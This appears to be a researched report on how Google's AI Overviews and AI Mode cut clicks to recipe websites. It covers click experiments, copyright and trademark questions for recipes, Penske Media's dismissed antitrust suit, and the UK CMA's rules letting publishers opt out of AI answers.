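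Per 1,000 searches, about 67 of the 370 visits with Overviews were very short, compared with about 112 of the 620 visits without them, or 18% in both cases. So of the 250 visits that Overviews remove, roughly 45 would have been very short and 205 would not. If half of the lost visits had been very short, the share without Overviews would have been about 31% instead of 18%, a gap that should have been easy to see in thousands of clicks.

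Google's total clicks could still remain stable if searches grew fast enough, though with 15% fewer clicks per search it would need about 18% more searches. Reid also wrote that traffic was moving between sites, with forums, videos and podcasts among those gaining. Recipe sites could therefore lose many visits while the total stayed the same. Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something the experiment could not, such as purchases, or might be looking only at clicks on links inside Overviews. Such links were too rare in the experiment to analyze separately.

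Purchases matter much less to a recipe site that depends on advertising than to a shop, and the experiment did measure how long visitors stayed. Reid's definition of quality is also very close to the first of the three measures, so the conflict is hard to explain as a difference in definitions. Agarwal assumes that Google has run the same experiment internally on millions of users.

### The AI Mode group and other studies of AI Mode

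The third group, which used AI Mode for every search, made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group. It made no organic clicks in 70% of its searches, compared with 60% in the control group. These figures probably understate the loss of clicks, because the researchers treated a whole conversation as one search and included every click in it, even if the person had asked about several different things.

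Those figures are only suggestive because many people left the AI Mode group, either by uninstalling the extension or by installing tools that forced Google back to its plain list of links. The people who most like opening websites were probably the most likely to leave. If so, those who remained would have clicked less than the control group even if AI Mode had changed nobody's behaviour. The average satisfaction rating would probably have been even lower if everyone had stayed, because people who hated AI Mode had more reason to quit.

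People who chose AI Mode for a long question may also have clicked differently from people who were forced to use it when looking for a bank's login page. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) found that only 0.34% of American searches reached AI Mode between January and April 2026, so AI Overviews must have accounted for far more of the lost traffic than AI Mode did at the time of the experiment.

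A second field experiment also found fewer clicks. Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, reported that people who used only AI Mode for a week clicked on websites 18.8 percentage points less often. This is probably the experiment that Stephanie Wang and four colleagues published in August. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*, quotes their paper's full title, which also includes the claim that AI in search did not improve the user's experience.

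#### What people do inside AI Mode

Usability studies have far fewer participants but can show why people don't click. For Citation Labs' *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper*, researchers recorded 48 Americans thinking aloud as they chose televisions, laptops, washing machines and car insurance. In 64% of the 149 tasks that used AI Mode, the person clicked on nothing, not even a product card inside Google. The share was 85% for insurance and 47% for washers and dryers. In tasks that used ordinary Google search, 89% of people clicked on something.

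People who left AI Mode mostly wanted to check a product they had already accepted. In ordinary search, people opened sites to discover and compare products. A recipe site might see the same change, with fewer visitors looking for a banana bread recipe and more checking the baking time for one they got from AI Mode.

The study has clear weaknesses. Citation Labs is a marketing firm, and it set the tasks itself. Its report also gives conflicting figures for how many people took their shortlist straight from the AI: 74% in the summary, 88% in the main text, and 80% based on the counts in one table (117 of 147). The finding that most people didn't click is more reliable than any exact percentage.

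Another small study got a different result. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode sends traffic on 69% of transactional queries* describes a test in which 52 people in the United States and Canada used AI Mode to find a dentist, a dermatologist or a Botox provider. They visited a website in 69% of sessions. A healthcare marketing firm ran the test, and its clients would welcome that result. Still, the two studies don't necessarily conflict. People choosing a doctor want to see who will treat them, and they can't get the treatment itself from the AI text. Participants in the Citation Labs study only had to name a shortlist, so they could stop before a real buyer would have to visit a shop.

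A full AI recipe gives people even less reason to leave than a shortlist of washing machines does, because they still have to buy the machine from somebody. According to the Search Engine Land article, businesses that rely on "how-to" traffic should be worried.

### What carries over to recipes

The experiment supports the bloggers' claim that AI text on the results page reduces visits, and that the lost visits are not mainly worthless ones. It is much less useful for estimating a particular recipe site's losses. If Overviews appeared on 41% of the searches that used to bring a site visitors, and reduced visits from those searches by 39.8%, the site would lose about 16% of its Google traffic. At 53%, the rate for informational searches, the loss would be about 21%. Even if all of those searches had an Overview, the average loss would be about 40%. Losses as large as the 80% that one blogger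 reported therefore require either an unusually strong effect on that site's subjects or some additional cause.

Recipes could lose more or fewer clicks than average, depending on whether the Overview gives the full method or only the key ingredients. Agarwal and Sen did not report results for recipes. Google was also changing its recipe results while they collected their data, so some participants may have seen the Overviews that Adam Gallagher noticed in January, which were shorter and lower on the page.

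The experiment covered only desktop computers. Many people look up recipes on a phone, where an Overview fills more of the screen, so the effect there might be larger. Hiding Overviews raised clicks by about 0.32 per search among people over 37, compared with 0.18 among younger people, so a site with mostly older readers might lose more clicks than average.

AI answers may replace some parts of a recipe page more easily than others. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares Reddit communities that AI Overviews can cite with adult-only ones that they can't. After Overviews expanded to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the citable communities rose by 12% relative to the adult-only ones. The gain was more than twice as large in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in those built around facts. After AI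 Mode launched, the opinion and experience communities' extra gain in comments disappeared, and their extra gain in the number of people commenting shrank by 59%.

A recipe page has both kinds of content. An AI answer can easily give the quantities, but readers' reports of how the cake froze or what happened when they used less sugar are closer to a Reddit discussion. The Reddit result gives bloggers some hope for that part of the page, though less once people move to AI Mode. The result also measures comments rather than visits, and a recipe site with 20 comments under each dish has far less discussion than Reddit.

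The experiment did not test Google's updates. Data collection ended on 10 February, more than three weeks before Google added recipe links for meal ideas to AI Mode and well before the June recipe cards. The cards sit above the AI text, in the position where the experiment found that Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary links the most, so they could recover some of the lost visits. But no group in the experiment saw links above an AI answer. Agarwal told Seufert that the effect of Google's more prominent links was still an open question.

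In an article about the policy implications, Agarwal and Sen wrote that the old links inside Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks. If that share refers to searches with an Overview, it comes to about 30 of the 370 clicks per 1,000 searches. A design that doubled the clicks on those links would add another 30, while the Overview removes 250. Recipe cards with photographs and ratings may get far more clicks than small source links, but they would need to get several times as many to make up for the loss.

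### Google's December click reports

In early December 2026, Google began adding the missing click data to its AI reports for site owners. Wilson-Beales (2026) reports in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* that, according to Google, half of the sites whose links appear daily in AI features have a higher click-through rate (the share of impressions that lead to a click) there than in Search overall. Most of the sites he checked did not fit this description, though he warned that they were not a fair sample.

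Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported that ten sites had a combined click-through rate in AI features that was less than half their rate in web search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, found that site owners were sharing widely varying results, some worse than ordinary search and some better. Google's statement is consistent with all of these results, since it means the other half of sites have a rate that is the same or lower. A site's rate for Search overall includes listings far down the page that hardly anyone opens, so a link in an AI answer can beat that average and still get fewer clicks than a first-place listing would have.

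The new reports can't show how much traffic AI answers have displaced, as Wilson-Beales pointed out. By the experiment's figures, a banana bread page that ranks first would get 230 clicks from 1,000 searches without an Overview and 120 with one above it. If the Overview also linked to the page and 30 people followed that link, the report would show 30 clicks from AI, but the page would have 80 fewer visits than it would without the Overview. Measuring that loss requires a comparison with people who saw no Overview.

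One site tried to get closer to an answer by withdrawing from Google's AI features. Southern (2026) reported in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* that the site estimated these features had been sending it 21% of its clicks, and that clicks on its regular listings may have risen after it withdrew. The 21% is well above the 8% in Agarwal and Sen's data, but one site's result is weak evidence about others, and people who searched after it withdrew could still see an AI answer made from its competitors' pages.

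## Copyright in recipes, the lawsuits and payment

Adam Gallagher told Food Blogger Pro in April 2026 that AI recipes were "a copyright issue, definitely" and that he had talked to lawyers about them. On whether Inspired Taste would do anything about it, he said, "Not yet." American copyright law may help him less than he hopes, because it protects the way someone writes up and photographs a recipe but generally not the recipe itself.

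### What copyright protects on a recipe page

The US Copyright Act doesn't protect procedures or processes, however original, and most of a recipe is a procedure. The US Copyright Office therefore treats a list of ingredients or a simple set of directions as unprotected. According to its guidance, it can register a creative explanation of how or why to do something, along with any photographs, but the registration won't cover the ingredients, the method or the finished dish.

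A leading case is Publications International v. Meredith (1996). Meredith had published a book of yogurt recipes and accused Publications International of copying some of them. A federal appeals court found nothing original in a functional list of ingredients, according to a law firm's article quoted on Campfyre, a discussion site. The court also treated the directions as unprotected procedures, but left open the possibility that a recipe with more creative writing could be protected. Two years later, in Lambing v. Godiva, another appeals court said that copyright does not protect recipes, without considering that possibility.

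Chloe Coscarelli, a vegan chef, later argued that her recipes deserved protection because they were unique, unlike simple ones. Judge Jesse Furman rejected that distinction, according to an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. He wrote that her story about how much her "furry friends" enjoyed her dog treats might qualify for copyright, but the ingredients and directions plainly did not. By that reasoning, the Gallaghers can't use copyright to stop anyone from putting cream in a key lime pie, even if they were the first to do so.

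A typical banana bread page contains both kinds of material:

| Part of the page | Does copyright protect it? |
| --- | --- |
| The title "Banana Bread" | No |
| Ingredients and quantities | No |
| "Bake at 350°F for 60 minutes" | Almost certainly not |
| A paragraph on why ripe bananas make a softer loaf | The wording, but not the advice |
| A story about the grandmother who baked it | Yes |
| Photographs | Yes, though a freelance photographer may own the rights |
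| A cooking video | Yes, but a blogger who uploads it to YouTube gives YouTube, a Google company, a broad licence to show it |
| Cook time and average rating | No |
| Readers' comments | Often, but the rights normally belong to the readers |

Google can therefore take the parts it needs most for an AI recipe without infringing copyright in them, and recipe markup makes those parts easy to find. A personal story published with the recipe has much stronger protection, but cooks don't need it to make the dish.

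Copyright begins when somebody writes the text or takes the photograph, so one commenter quoted by PPC Land exaggerated in claiming that American law gives unregistered work no enforceable protection at all. But the owner of an American work has to register it before suing, and registering late can rule out statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of the actual loss. This matters for a recipe blogger, who would struggle to show how much money they lost because of one photograph in one AI answer.

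### A blend, a close copy and a borrowed photograph

Suppose AI Mode takes its banana bread quantities from one blog and its oven temperature from another, then writes the steps in its own words. The bloggers probably couldn't claim copyright in that answer, because it contains only unprotected facts from their pages. A Frankenstein recipe like this may be the worst result for the cook but one of the legally safest for Google. The bloggers could still object that Google copied their whole pages, stories included, while preparing the answer. Google would probably defend that copying as fair use, which allows some copying of protected work without permission.

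If AI Mode follows one page almost word for word, whether it infringes copyright depends on which words it copies. Bjork Ostrom suggested on the podcast that an exact copy would raise a copyright problem because it includes the instructions. The Coscarelli ruling makes that doubtful for plain directions. If 220 words of a 250-word answer were ingredients and simple steps, the blogger would have only the other 30 to argue over. The blogger would have a better case if AI Mode copied several paragraphs of kitchen advice.

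Google could argue fair use here too. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Agarwal and Sen's finding that AI Overviews reduce clicks could help a blogger on the last factor. But Google could reply that the cook stayed on Google's page for the quantities, which anyone may copy, rather than for the blogger's protected prose.

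The strongest copyright claim arises when AI Mode shows a blended recipe with a site's own photograph, which Gallagher says it has done with Inspired Taste's pictures. A photograph can be protected even if the recipe it shows is not. In its defense, Google can cite Perfect 10 v. Amazon (2007), in which a federal appeals court found that the thumbnails in Google's image search were probably fair use, partly because they directed people to the original source. An unlinked photograph beside a blended recipe doesn't direct people to its source. The June 2026 recipe cards fit the precedent much better because each picture links to the creator's page.

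iAfrica concluded that recipe creators have "little legal protection". That is about right for a reworded blend, but it leaves out the photographs, which could give a blogger a claim even when the text doesn't.

### A site's name on a recipe it didn't write

Putting Inspired Taste's name on somebody else's recipe is more a trademark problem than a copyright one, because a false recipe may copy almost nothing. Trademark law covers uses of a name that are likely to confuse people about who made or approved a product. The name doesn't always have to be registered, but the site must show that people associate the name with its recipes.

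Google may use the name without permission to refer to the site accurately. For example, an AI answer could say that Inspired Taste puts cream in its key lime pie. That defence is harder to use when the answer presents a pie without cream as the site's own. Google could still argue that it meant the name to identify a source, or that its warnings about AI mistakes make confusion less likely. A court would need evidence of what searchers actually believed, and the Gallaghers' reports of confused readers would not be enough on their own.

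The Supreme Court narrowed one type of false-attribution claim in Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003). It held that trademark law did not require a company that sold somebody else's material as its own to credit the original creator. A blogger whose recipe appears without a name would therefore have trouble suing under trademark law for the missing credit. The Gallaghers' complaint is the reverse, since their name appears on a recipe that isn't theirs.

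Dow Jones and the New York Post made a similar complaint in their 2024 lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity, which they accused of attributing invented text to their newspapers. Inspired Taste had not sued Google as of Gallagher's April interview. It is unclear whether any other recipe publisher has brought a claim over the use of its name.

### Penske Media's lawsuit against Google

In his July 2026 post on AI recipes, Gallagher wrote that the legal arguments in one case quote him at paragraph 123, according to PPC Land. He didn't name the case, but it is almost certainly Penske Media v. Google. MLex's *Publishers add tying claim in amended US antitrust complaint against Google* (2025) reported Penske's amended complaint on 4 December 2025, and Inspired Taste posted about being quoted in a lawsuit the next day, as Search Engine Roundtable showed. Penske later cited paragraphs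 122 and 123 of that complaint in a court filing as a collection of publishers' statements, including one that Google was "holding us hostage".

Penske Media and its subsidiaries sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in September 2025. Penske owns more than 25 print and digital titles, including Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard. In the original complaint, Penske Media (2025) accused Google of using its search monopoly to make publishers supply material for AI answers that compete with them. Search Engine Land reported Penske's claim that AI Overviews appeared on about 20% of the searches that linked to its sites. Penske blamed AI Overviews for a one-third fall in its affiliate revenue, the commissions it earns when readers buy products through its links.

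#### Why Penske used competition law

Penske did not sue for copyright infringement. CJR (2025) called its approach innovative and noted that publishers and authors had suffered two setbacks that June, in copyright cases against Anthropic and Meta. Those cases were about training AI models on books. A recipe site's complaint about AI Mode also involves grounding and the answer AI Mode generates, so rulings on training would settle only part of it.

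Penske Media's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out the competition argument. Judge Amit Mehta had found in an earlier case that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, with 89.2% of the market. Penske argued that Google used this power to require publishers who wanted visitors from Google Search to also let it republish their content, train AI on it and use it for grounding, all without payment.

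Penske said it could not reject Google's terms and rely on visitors from other search engines, because almost all of its search traffic came from Google. As evidence that the content had a price, it noted that some AI companies without a search monopoly had paid tens of millions of dollars for licences. It said Google harmed it both by not paying for the content and by using that content to take away visits.

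Penske called this arrangement "coercive reciprocal dealing" and also accused Google of illegal tying (making customers accept one product or condition to get another). Its other claims included attempted monopolisation and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at Penske's expense).

An antitrust claim could have suited recipe sites better than a copyright claim. Copyright doesn't protect an ingredient list, but the list can still be valuable to an AI company, so a blogger might argue that a monopolist had obtained it on unfair terms. The blogger would not need to prove that AI Mode had copied any particular sentence.

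#### Google's defence and the ruling

A Google spokesperson called Penske's claims "meritless" and said AI Overviews make Search more helpful and send traffic to more sites. In court, Google mainly argued that it had never made the agreement on which Penske's case depended. Whitford (2025), in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*, reported that Google made the same argument about Chegg, an online education company that had brought a similar suit. Google said it had never promised publishers visits and could not force people to click on links.

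Google also described AI Overviews as an improvement to its product and said the law generally lets a company refuse to deal with others on their preferred terms. Penske replied that it wasn't complaining about a refusal to deal, since Google dealt with publishers every day. It said the condition Google attached to those dealings was unlawful.

On 30 September 2026, Mehta dismissed both lawsuits. He accepted that publishers expect visits in return for making their pages available, but wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Rao, 2026, *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*). He concluded that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

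On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Mehta therefore did not find that AI Overviews are harmless, and better evidence of lost traffic would not have fixed the problem he identified. He expressed some sympathy for publishers but suggested that Congress or regulators might be better placed to help them.

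A recipe blogger who brought the same claim would face the same difficulty. Google published guidelines, the blogger followed them and visitors came, but that is closer to an expectation than a contract. Gallagher had argued on the podcast that AI recipes under his site's name were anti-competitive and therefore illegal for a monopoly. Mehta's ruling makes that argument harder to win but does not decide whether Google may use the site's photographs or put the site's name on the wrong recipe.

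Mehta had already dismissed another publishers' suit on 20 March, for different reasons. Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, which own local newspapers in Arkansas and Mississippi, had accused Google of monopolising internet search and online news. According to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026), he found that they lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the claim, and had not plausibly shown that Google had monopoly power in online news.

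Southern (2026) reported in *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* that publishers in a newer case accused Google of training Gemini on works they had supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Scholar. No court had ruled on the claims when he wrote in July. A win for the plaintiffs could matter to cookbook publishers, but it wouldn't necessarily stop AI Mode from retrieving free recipe pages.

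### Quick View and the paid news pilot

Rao cited The Information's view that the September ruling left publishers with few options besides licensing deals with Google. Google had already tried a similar arrangement with recipes in October 2024, when it began testing Quick View, the button that opens a recipe inside the search page. The button sometimes also showed readers' comments. Google called the test an "early-stage experiment", according to PPC Land.

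Quick View showed one creator's recipe, so it avoided the main risk of blending several, and Google had chosen creators to work with instead of using everyone's pages. But Barry Schwartz warned at the time that Quick View left people little reason to click through to the site. The terms of the test, including whether Google paid the creators, remain unclear. If a site earned Midwest Foodie's 2025 advertising rate of $73.70 per thousand visits and Quick View replaced 10,000 visits, the site would need $737 to make up for the lost income.

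On 10 December 2025, eight days after Gallagher publicly complained to Nick Fox, Google announced a pilot for news publishers that includes payment. PPC Land named nine participants, including The Washington Post, The Guardian, Germany's Der Spiegel and Spain's El País.

The pilot includes AI-written overviews of the publishers' articles. Google has not disclosed how much it pays, so nobody outside the deals can tell whether the money would make up for a publisher's lost visits. The announcement did not mention recipe publishers. Some participants also publish recipes, and a Washington Post recipe was among the ten sources for the meatball recipe that AI Mode gave Karen Tedesco. The pilot is for news, so Google did not necessarily pay the newspaper for that use.

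Recipe bloggers would negotiate from a weak position if they offered only text. Google can legally use the facts in a banana bread recipe, and if one blogger refused a deal, it could turn to hundreds of similar recipes. Photographs and videos would give them more to sell. A company such as Raptive, which already manages advertising for many sites, might also get better terms by offering Google a large collection than any one blogger could get.

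## The British rule that lets publishers leave AI answers

A recipe site can't bargain with Google over AI answers unless it can refuse to appear in them. Until the summer of 2026, refusing also damaged the site's ordinary search listing, because Google uses the same crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages) to collect pages for both. The UK's competition regulator has since required Google to let sites opt out of AI answers without losing their ordinary search listings.

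### The older controls

A site can block Google's crawler or give a page the label "noindex", but either also removes it from the ordinary search results.

A milder label, "nosnippet", tells Google not to show any of a page's text in its results, which keeps the page out of AI answers too. But Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, pointed out that it also removes the snippet from the page's ordinary listing. The banana bread page would then appear with little more than its title, next to competing listings that have descriptions.

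The third control, Google-Extended, doesn't affect a page's ordinary search listing. PPC Land explained that it is an entry in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, rather than a separate crawler. Google's usual crawler still collects the page, but the entry limits its use for training and for grounding in products outside Search, such as the Gemini app. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, a help page for site owners, Google-Extended also limits training of the models that write AI answers in Search, so it has more to do with Search than Adam Gallagher suggested. But it doesn't cover grounding in AI Mode, the use that bloggers object to most.

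### The publisher conduct requirement

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, decided in October 2025 that Google had "strategic market status" in general search. This status lets the CMA impose binding rules on Google, called conduct requirements. The CMA proposed one on AI answers in January 2026 and imposed the final version on 3 June. It gave its reasons in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

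A "publisher" is anyone who makes content available on the web to people using Google Search in the UK, so a one-person food blog has the same rights as a national newspaper. The publisher doesn't have to be British. Inspired Taste, an American site, can use the rule to keep its hummus recipe out of an AI answer for someone in Manchester, but the rule doesn't cover an answer for someone in Chicago. The CMA wanted all these sites to have the same choice, partly so that a site that opted out would be less likely to lose readers to rivals that couldn't opt out.

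#### Which uses a site can refuse

| How Google might use a recipe page | Can the site refuse under the rule? |
| --- | --- |
| Grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes |
| Training the models that write those answers | Yes, but only for future training |
| Training or grounding outside Search, such as in the Gemini app | Yes |
| Getting the recipe from another company that Google pays to crawl the site | Yes, if the site has already refused the use |
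| Getting the recipe from an open-source dataset | No |

Training includes fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further for a particular task. The CMA had left fine-tuning out of its January proposal. Publishers objected that Google could then fine-tune its models on pages they had withdrawn from grounding. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost visits, and that a control over it could make Google worse at judging how relevant the withdrawn pages were. The CMA sided with the publishers.

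However, Google doesn't have to remove anything its models have already learned. A ten-year-old food blog can keep new recipes out of training, but it may be too late to keep out most of its archive.

The exception for open-source datasets also weakens the control. Publishers told the CMA that some of these datasets contain material of doubtful legality. The CMA still let Google use them because anyone else can. If someone had copied a blogger's recipes into such a dataset, opting out would not stop Google from using that copy.

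#### Control by site, directory and page

The rule requires Google to let publishers refuse grounding in Search for a whole site, a single directory (a section of the site) or a single page. The CMA expected more publishers to use the control if they could withdraw only some of their content. For example, a recipe site might withdraw its 50 best-known recipes but leave its guides to measuring flour available for AI answers.

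Google argued that page-level control would confuse users and require it to keep recrawling pages, which would burden both Google and publishers. The CMA said it had seen no evidence that extra crawling would be necessary. Google later accepted that page-level control was feasible but said it needed nine months to build it.

Many publishers also wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA accepted that these could work but worried that they would make the choice too complicated. The lack of separate controls hurts recipe sites, which can't choose to appear in only one of the two. Gallagher, for example, liked the short Overviews he saw in January far more than AI Mode's full recipes.

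#### Protection for sites that opt out

Google must not lower a site's ordinary ranking or display its ordinary listing differently because the site has opted out. The CMA also added a provision against retaliation outside the UK. Without it, an American food blogger might hesitate to opt out for British searchers in case Google lowered the blog's ranking in the United States, where it probably has many more readers.

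A blogger would find it hard to detect a penalty, since rankings often change for other reasons. The CMA will rely partly on Google's compliance reports, which are due every six months in the first year and then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. It can also demand information or order an independent report. Publishers had asked for an independent audit at the start, but the CMA decided this wasn't necessary.

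#### Attribution and data for sites that stay

If a site stays in AI answers, Google must take reasonable steps to attribute its content clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach it. Google may also consider user experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources, which leaves it a lot of freedom over where to put a link and how large to make it.

The CMA dropped guidance that referred to sources making a "significant contribution" to an answer, because such sources are technically hard to identify. In a blended recipe, the butter might come from one page and the oven temperature from another, while both pages list the same amount of sugar.

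The CMA also decided against making Google publish figures on how often its AI answers are right. It said that requiring this of Google alone could put the company at a disadvantage, and that it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. Google only has to explain how it checks accuracy.

Gallagher's request for an official complaints channel also failed. Several publishers had asked the CMA for something similar, but it considered a dedicated process too onerous because Google's index covers billions of sites. It pointed instead to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI answers and the option of withdrawing the affected pages.

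Google must also tell publishers how often their links appear in AI answers and how often people click them, separately from the rest of Search, though it can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. It must let sites identify which visits came from an AI feature. A recipe blogger could then compare those visitors with other visitors by how many pages they open and how much advertising income they bring, which would directly test Google's claim that they are more valuable.

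Google released the click figures worldwide on 1 December 2026, two days before the deadline. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google groups the searches by topic and, citing privacy, doesn't show individual ones. A blogger might therefore learn that people found the site through AI searches about pies, but not how many of them had typed the site's name.

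Google updated its written guidance the same week. *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google added a section on controlling how a site's content appears in AI features and linked to an explanation of how it handles attribution and factuality.

#### Deadlines and what the CMA left for later

Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed it. Google has until 3 March 2027 to introduce page-level control over grounding.

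The CMA considered making Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, as many publishers wanted. It concluded that this would be about as effective as better controls but would cost more. It also didn't require Google to pay anyone. Some publishers argued that they needed payment terms because they couldn't realistically leave AI Overviews. The CMA said it would watch whether publishers could get fair payment and would bring forward further measures "if needed".

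### The fair ranking requirement

On 17 June the CMA imposed a second rule, which is due to take effect on 17 December 2026. The rule, set out in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. Google must also explain how it ranks results and give enough notice of major changes that could affect publishers. It must let publishers raise concerns about such changes and about manual actions, which are penalties that Google's staff apply to a site.

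The notice could help recipe sites, which can lose half their traffic after a ranking change, especially if Google announced the change before Thanksgiving instead of during it. The rule probably won't remove full AI recipes, because it concerns how Google ranks sites. Google could treat every site fairly and still place its own complete recipe above all of them.

### Google's control in Search Console

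Google had said in March that it was developing an opt-out, and it announced a test on the day the CMA imposed the publisher requirement. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a switch in Search Console that was at first available to some British site owners. Google began acting on their choices on 17 June. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that by 31 August Google was making the switch available worldwide. The worldwide release goes beyond the rule, which covers only answers for people in the UK.

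The switch includes every site by default. An owner who opts a site out removes its links and content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of recommended pages. The change normally takes a day or two, though some pages take longer because Google's systems still hold older copies. Google says the choice doesn't affect ranking elsewhere in Search. It doesn't affect AI training either, so an owner who wants to refuse both uses also has to set Google-Extended.

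An owner can already choose a different setting for one section of a site by registering that section separately in Search Console. A blog with all its dessert recipes under "/desserts/" could withdraw them and leave its dinner recipes in. This doesn't help a blog that keeps every recipe directly under its main address. Its owner might be able to register recipes one at a time, but that would be tedious for several hundred recipes.

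#### What early users found

Few results are available because most publishers hadn't tried the switch by November. In *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, Abu-Fadel (2026) quoted Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews, as saying that "everyone is holding off". Publishers had no click figures, so they didn't know how much traffic they would lose by opting out. The Economist Group hadn't tested the controls either. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said it was still important to be where users are.

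Only one site has published results from opting out. AI features had been sending it about 21% of its clicks, and clicks on its regular listings may have risen after it opted out. Unless that rise made up for the lost clicks, the site ended up with fewer clicks overall.

Publishers have one less reason to wait now that they have the click figures, but the figures arrived at a bad time for an experiment. Dicker expected publishers to be reluctant to change anything around Black Friday, and recipe sites have the same problem until New Year. A blogger who opted out in early January would see traffic fall anyway as holiday baking ended. Page-level control will allow a better test from March. The blogger could withdraw a random half of the site's cake recipes from AI answers and compare the two halves' total clicks, since seasonal changes would affect both alike.

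### A recipe site's choice

When a site opts out, Google can still answer the search from other sites' pages. Google warns owners that content from those pages "may appear similar to yours". Search Engine Land, writing about AI search in general, said the opt-out changes which brands can appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode, which otherwise continue as before.

An opted-out recipe site would also lose the recipe cards that Google put above AI Mode's answers in June, because its links can't appear in those features. Southern (2026), in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*, noted that Google was putting Top Stories inside AI Overviews while it rolled out the opt-out, so a news site that opts out could lose those links too. Opting out therefore means giving up more as Google adds good links to its AI answers.

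The table uses the click experiment's figures to give a rough idea of how many clicks per 1,000 searches are at stake for a first-place page. The figure of 30 clicks from links inside the AI answer is invented.

| What happens | Clicks on the ordinary listing | Clicks from the AI answer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The site stays in | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| The site leaves and Google answers from rivals' pages | 120 | 0 | 120 |
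| The site leaves and Google shows no AI answer | 230 | 0 | 230 |

The site gains from leaving only if that removes the AI answer from more than about 27% of these searches. For "banana bread recipe", the share would be close to zero because Google has hundreds of other recipes to use. It could be higher for an unusual dish that only a few sites cover. The calculation also assumes that an answer without the site's page would be just as satisfying. If it were noticeably worse, more people might scroll down to the ordinary links.

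Recipe sites might do better if they all left together, since Google would have much less material to base its answers on. But each site would have a reason to go back, because the few that stayed would get all the links. Google's models could also write a passable banana bread recipe from their training alone. These are serious weaknesses in the CMA's expectation that the control will help publishers bargain with Google.

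David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers on AI standards, thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic to keep them in its AI products voluntarily, so it doesn't have to offer them anything else. Based on the figures above, 30 clicks would be enough to keep them in.

Some bloggers may want to opt out anyway. A site that gets hardly any clicks from AI answers has little to lose, and its owner may not want Google to use the site's photographs beside a recipe that nobody has cooked.

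### Whether opting out protects a site's name

Opting out stops Google from using a site's pages to write the answer, so AI Mode could no longer combine the egg yolks from Inspired Taste's key lime pie with the condensed milk from another recipe. It doesn't reliably stop a blended recipe from appearing under the site's name, because Google's description of the control covers the site's links and content but not its name.

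The name can appear in the answer for other reasons. Someone who searches for "inspired taste key lime pie" has supplied it. Other websites may mention the pie or have copied the recipe, and the model may have learned from its training to associate the name with certain dishes. Excluding Inspired Taste presumably wouldn't exclude the Gallaghers' YouTube videos, which are on a different website.

Opting out could even make a false recipe worse. AI Mode could no longer get the correct quantities from the original page, and no card above the text would link to that page. But Google might also find too little material to write an answer and show only ordinary links, which is what the Gallaghers want. Nobody has published a test of branded recipe searches that shows which happens more often.

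The CMA suggested that publishers with concerns about attribution could withdraw the affected pages. That makes sense if an AI answer misquotes a page, but not if it puts the site's name on a made-up recipe. Google told the CMA that page-level opt-outs were not guaranteed to fix systematic problems with accuracy.

The attribution duty may be more useful here. If AI Mode takes quantities from another site and presents them as Inspired Taste's, it has attributed them inaccurately. But Google only has to take reasonable steps to prevent this, and the CMA accepted that AI answers can't always be completely accurate. One incorrect pie recipe would therefore be weak evidence of a breach, while a long record of false recipes that Google knew about and didn't correct would be much stronger evidence.

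### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation into Google's AI answers on 9 December 2025. Crofts and Hirst (2025) reported in *Google's AI Overviews targeted in new EU antitrust probe* that the Commission suspected Google of subjecting publishers to "unfair trading conditions". Fortune (2025) described a concern that Google had used publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them or letting them opt out. According to Capital Brief's *EU probes Google over AI overviews, YouTube content use*, the Commission was also examining whether Google's privileged access to this content disadvantaged rival AI companies.

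Google's new switch may address the concern about choice, but it does not address payment. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the switch and what would influence their decision, with replies due by 28 August. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) said the replies could determine the outcome of the case.

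Publishers' stated choices may be hard to interpret. If most say they will stay in AI answers, Google can argue that they value the traffic. But a recipe site that has lost 110 clicks to the AI answer may be unhappy with the arrangement and still stay in to keep 30.

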